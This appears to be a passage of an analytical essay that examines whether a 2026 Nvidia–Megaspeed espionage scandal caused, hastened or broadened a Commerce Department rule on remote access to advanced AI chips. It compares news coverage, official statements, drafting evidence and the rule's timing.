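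### What news outlets wrote

Nextgov made the strongest causal claim, calling the rule "the first policy response to the scandal" in its one-sentence description of Dille's article. "Response" implies that the scandal led to the rule, although journalists sometimes use the word for whatever a government does next. Nextgov did not attribute the claim to an official, and no other outlet appears to have used the phrase.

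Other outlets mostly reported the order of events. The headline of CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) suggests a cause without asserting one. Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), placed "increased scrutiny" of chip exports between the scandal and the rule.

| Source | Wording | What it asserts |
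|---|---|---|
| Dille (Nextgov) | "the first policy response to the scandal" | Cause |
| Political Wire (quoting Bloomberg) | "following increased scrutiny over semiconductor exports after an alleged espionage scandal" | Order of events, with a hint of cause |
| CBS News | The regulations "follow last week's shock resignation" | Order of events |
| NPR | "amid the fallout at Nvidia" | Timing |
| Johnson (CyberScoop) | "issued days after" Jensen Huang stepped down | Timing |
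| Inquisitr | "days after Jensen Huang resigned" | Timing |

Further down, CBS News came closer to a causal claim. It wrote that Jensen Huang's exit had "heightened concerns" about Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, but it did not say whose concerns. If the officials who approved the rule shared those concerns, the scandal influenced them.

NPR connected the rule with Megaspeed in a photo caption, writing that the company was suspected of selling Chinese firms remote access to American chips and that the rule would restrict such access. The caption shows that the scandal and the rule concern the same kind of business, but not that the scandal caused the rule.

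Two law firms described the rule's background differently. Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, called the rule "long-awaited" and attributed it to concerns about foreign adversaries renting computing power. It did not mention the scandal. Morrison Foerster wrote that BIS acted amid global attention to chip diversion and predictions of "intense congressional oversight". This probably alludes to the Megaspeed scandal, but the firm calls it a "backdrop" and places the rule in a trend toward tighter controls that began in October 2022.

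### What officials wrote

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not mention Nvidia or Megaspeed in its press release. It attributes the rule to rapid advances in cloud computing, which have made it easier to use American chips from abroad. A Forbes report, quoted in Slashdot's *US Closes Loophole That Allowed China To Remotely Access Nvidia Chips* (2026), led with this explanation. This is a reasonable argument for a rule, but it does not explain why BIS issued one in November 2026, because cloud computing was already common enough in 2009 for BIS to issue an opinion on it.

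Neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia appears in the rule's summary or in the opening explanation of its purpose. Bureaucracy Times also reports that the rule does not identify Megaspeed as its cause.

This silence is weak evidence against a connection. Agencies usually justify regulations in general terms, and Megaspeed was under criminal investigation. Admitting that a scandal had prompted the rule would also have embarrassed the administration. But the Commerce and Justice departments were willing to discuss Megaspeed in public. Their joint statement, published the same day, had the company's name in its title.

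John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, also left the scandal out of his statement on the rule, which the committee published on 16 November. He did not mention Nvidia, Megaspeed or either Huang, and wrote of loopholes that China had been exploiting "for years". He knew about the scandal, because he had asked Jensen Huang for a briefing on it eleven days earlier.

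Moolenaar's statement and the House's 369–22 vote for the Remote Access Security Act in January show that the rule had supporters with older reasons for wanting it. The statement is weaker evidence of why the administration acted when it did, because Moolenaar, a Republican chairman, had little to gain by suggesting that a Republican administration had needed a scandal before it would close the loophole.

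### Treasury and the pen

In a release dated 15 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, wrote that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council were behind the rule, which it described as "written by and at the direction of" those two bodies. Two days earlier, Lotz reported, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had blamed Commerce for the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed, saying that "Commerce has the pen". Whoever drafted the release may have been answering him by naming Treasury as an author of the rule.

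If the sentence is literally true, it could have two explanations. Treasury and the council may have been writing the rule since the summer, in which case their authorship has nothing to do with the scandal. Or they may have taken over the draft in November because the White House had lost patience with Commerce. If so, the scandal changed who controlled the rule and probably how fast it moved.

The rule does not settle who wrote it. According to its summary, Commerce "is establishing new rules", and the contacts listed for questions are two Bureau of Industry and Security officials. Both would be normal whoever wrote the text, because Commerce has the legal power to issue it. Wiley Rein's summary of the press release keeps "at the direction of" but omits "written by", perhaps because the firm found that claim hard to believe.

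### Could the scandal have produced the rule?

The evidence suggests that the scandal did not cause the rule. There were signs of drafting before 29 October, and the text does not concentrate on the conduct that caused the outrage. The Information reported in late August that a small group was working on a remote access rule, two months before the public heard of Alice Huang's alleged intelligence ties.

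The rule also includes provisions that someone responding to Megaspeed would have had little reason to write. It tightens the checks that chip factories make on chip designers, but Megaspeed does not design chips. It repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, as the administration had promised in May 2025. It also requires licenses for Brazil, where Megaspeed has no known projects.

The rule's length, 132 pages according to Johnson, is weak evidence of when work on it began. Experienced lawyers could write that much in 18 days, especially since amendments to export rules repeat a lot of existing text. But they would also have needed to settle on a threshold for computing power and find a legal basis for controlling remote access, which BIS had treated as outside its rules since 2009.

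A more plausible version is that officials wrote the rule before the scandal but would never have released it without the scandal. NPR reports that the administration had resisted additional rules of this kind, and Commerce had withdrawn a licensing plan in March after industry objected. Officials could easily have dropped the summer draft too.

However, the administration's resistance was already weakening. BIS issued its guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in May 2026, and by August officials were writing the remote access rule. They presumably had some reason to think their superiors might approve it. The scandal may have been necessary for the rule's release, but nobody has reported that officials had abandoned the draft before October.

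The government also knew about the Megaspeed affair long before the public did. Commerce had been investigating the company since 2024, and Marco Rubio, then national security adviser, had helped prepare the classified document on Alice Huang that senior officials received by May 2026. The National Security Council, which supports the national security adviser, is one of the two bodies that BIS credits with writing the rule.

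The August draft came before the public scandal but after the government had reasons to worry about Megaspeed. Officials could have started work on remote access partly because of what they had learned about the company, but there is no public evidence that they did, and they had plenty of other reasons. The topic tags on The Information's August story include DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese AI developers, but not Megaspeed. The tags reflect an editor's view of the story, so they are only weak evidence of the drafters' motives.

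### Did it hasten the release?

If the scandal hastened the rule, there should be evidence that a draft already existed, that something was delaying it, and that people under pressure then released it quickly. The draft and the pressure are well documented, but the evidence about what delayed the draft is less clear.

Reuters reported on 12 November that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push out Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (cited in Mollman 2026, *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus*). National security hawks in both parties were also criticizing his department. A strict new export rule would have been useful to him, whatever he thought of its merits.

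On 12 November, four days before the release, The Information wrote that the rule could help the Commerce Department "push back on criticism" over the scandal. This was a prediction about how the rule might be used, and no official has publicly given it as the motive. If Treasury and the National Security Council really wrote the rule, Commerce's wish to answer its critics would not easily explain it. But the White House also had reason to look tougher, because the Times had reported two days earlier that Trump played down warnings about Alice Huang.

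The same article is evidence that the resignation played no role. The outlet's two sources said Commerce was already finalizing the rule on the day Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had left, and officials could hardly have brought a complicated regulation to that stage in a few hours. If the scandal hastened the rule, the pressure probably came from the reports about Alice Huang and the government's handling of them, which had been building since 29 October.

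Axios described Lutnick on 11 November as the main bottleneck for a major national security policy, according to Raw Story's *Trump’s cabinet turns on Lutnick for stalling China AI chip crackdown* (2026). The administration disputes the account, and Mollman reports that a Commerce spokesperson denied that the reported confrontation between Bessent and Lutnick took place.

If Axios meant the remote access rule, its report is the best evidence that the scandal hastened the rule, because the rule came out five days after the public learned who was allegedly blocking it. But Mollman says the confrontation was about Commerce's failure to blacklist Megaspeed. The two complaints could easily have come up together, since both were about Commerce being slow to restrict chips.

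Blacklisting Megaspeed would have answered the critics more directly than a rule for data centers all over the world, but BIS did not blacklist the company until 23 November, a week after it issued the rule. BIS was under pressure and probably issued the rule first because it was nearly finished, while the blacklisting may have had to wait for the Justice Department.

### "Rushing" and an unfinished edit

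Johnson wrote that Commerce was "rushing" to put the rule in place and noted that agencies often reserve interim final rules for emergencies. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) similarly called the procedure a shortcut for when an agency thinks waiting would cause harm.

Skipping advance notice and comment is a weaker sign of urgency for export controls than for most agencies' rules, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce issue rules without them. Johnson notes that the department cited this authority. It therefore did not have to show an emergency, and it had used the same procedure for its main chip rules in 2022 and 2023. Advance notice would also have given Chinese companies two months or more to arrange shipments before the controls began.

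The rule's text is better evidence of haste. In the summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security writes that the restrictions will "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern from using" advanced chips, which is ungrammatical. A little later, it requires some data centers to get a license "with 90 days" instead of within 90 days. The docket number, 261116-0005, apparently begins with the date 16 November 2026, so Commerce may have completed the paperwork on the day it released the text. The press release is dated 15 November, which may be another slip, since most news outlets reported the release on the 16th.

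None of this is conclusive. Long regulations often contain mistakes, and the recent order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" would have forced late edits anyway. Still, mistakes in the first few pages of a major rule, which lawyers around the world were certain to read, suggest nobody had much time for a last check.

The release date is also hard to explain without outside pressure. BIS published the rule on the day Trump left for his expected meeting with Xi Jinping. Without that pressure, the administration would probably have waited until he returned, unless it wanted the rule as leverage in the talks. No official has described the rule as leverage.

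### Did it make the rule broader?

The license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is the most likely addition. It deals with smuggling, the subject on which Commerce was most criticized, and Commerce could have restricted remote access without it. Megaspeed had operations or projects in the four Asian countries. Morrison Foerster also writes that people had generally expected some of the rule's changes but not others, which would fit late additions to the draft.

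But officials had other reasons to choose these countries. Southeast Asia has many of the data centers that serve Chinese customers, and the draft that The Information described in August already concerned access through countries such as Thailand and Singapore. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Commerce had drafted restrictions on AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand because of smuggling to China. The five-country requirement may therefore revive an older plan. Because BIS gave no country-by-country evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether Megaspeed's activities affected the list.

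Changes that surprised lawyers were not necessarily made late. Officials may have kept them secret, as they normally would with a control that buyers could try to avoid by ordering early.

The scandal may also have influenced what BIS said about the legal status of earlier data centers with Chinese customers. BIS's assertions, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable, could matter to anyone investigating a company that ran such data centers before November 2026, and Megaspeed was the most prominent example. But BIS might have made the same assertions without the scandal, to discourage other operators, so they do not show that the drafters were thinking of Megaspeed.

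The scandal is less likely to have prompted the chip-factory provisions and the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, because neither addresses the conduct in the news. Officials may have been waiting for a suitable rule to include them in. If so, the scandal could have affected the timing of these changes but not their content.

### How likely is a coincidence?

The timing of the scandal and the rule may be a coincidence. Officials could have released the rule at about the same time without the scandal, since the group had been at work since July or August and four months is a reasonable time for a rule of this kind.

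As a rough calculation, suppose that the scandal had no effect and that officials were equally likely to release the rule on any day in the six months after The Information's August report. The chance of a release within 18 days of the first story about Alice Huang would then be about one in ten. That slightly overstates the case against coincidence, since a release within 30 days would also have looked suspicious, and the chance of that is about one in six.

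Those odds make a coincidence unlikely but quite possible, and they are correct only if the rule was equally likely to come out on any day. The midterm elections on 3 November make that doubtful. Administrations often hold back rules that powerful industries dislike until after an election, so mid-November was a natural time for this one even without a scandal.

The election results also gave the administration a reason to move before January, when Democrats take control of Congress. Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, told NPR that more investigations into what Trump knew about the affair were likely after that. Democrats would probably have examined chip exports in any case, but the scandal made the subject much more urgent.

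The scandal more likely hastened the rule, probably by weeks or a few months, than coincided with it by chance. Hastening better explains the pressure on Lutnick, the signs of haste and the date of Trump's trip. Each also has an explanation unrelated to the scandal, but the timing was a coincidence only if all of those explanations are right. It is harder to say whether the rule would have failed without the scandal, because that depends on private decisions made between August and October.

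Dated drafts would settle most of these questions by showing whether the five countries were on the list before 29 October and who was writing the text at each stage. The Senate Banking Committee's chairman has ordered Commerce to keep its records on Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, but that order may not cover drafts of a general rule. Senators could also ask Lutnick at the 17 December hearing when he first received the draft and what he did with it.
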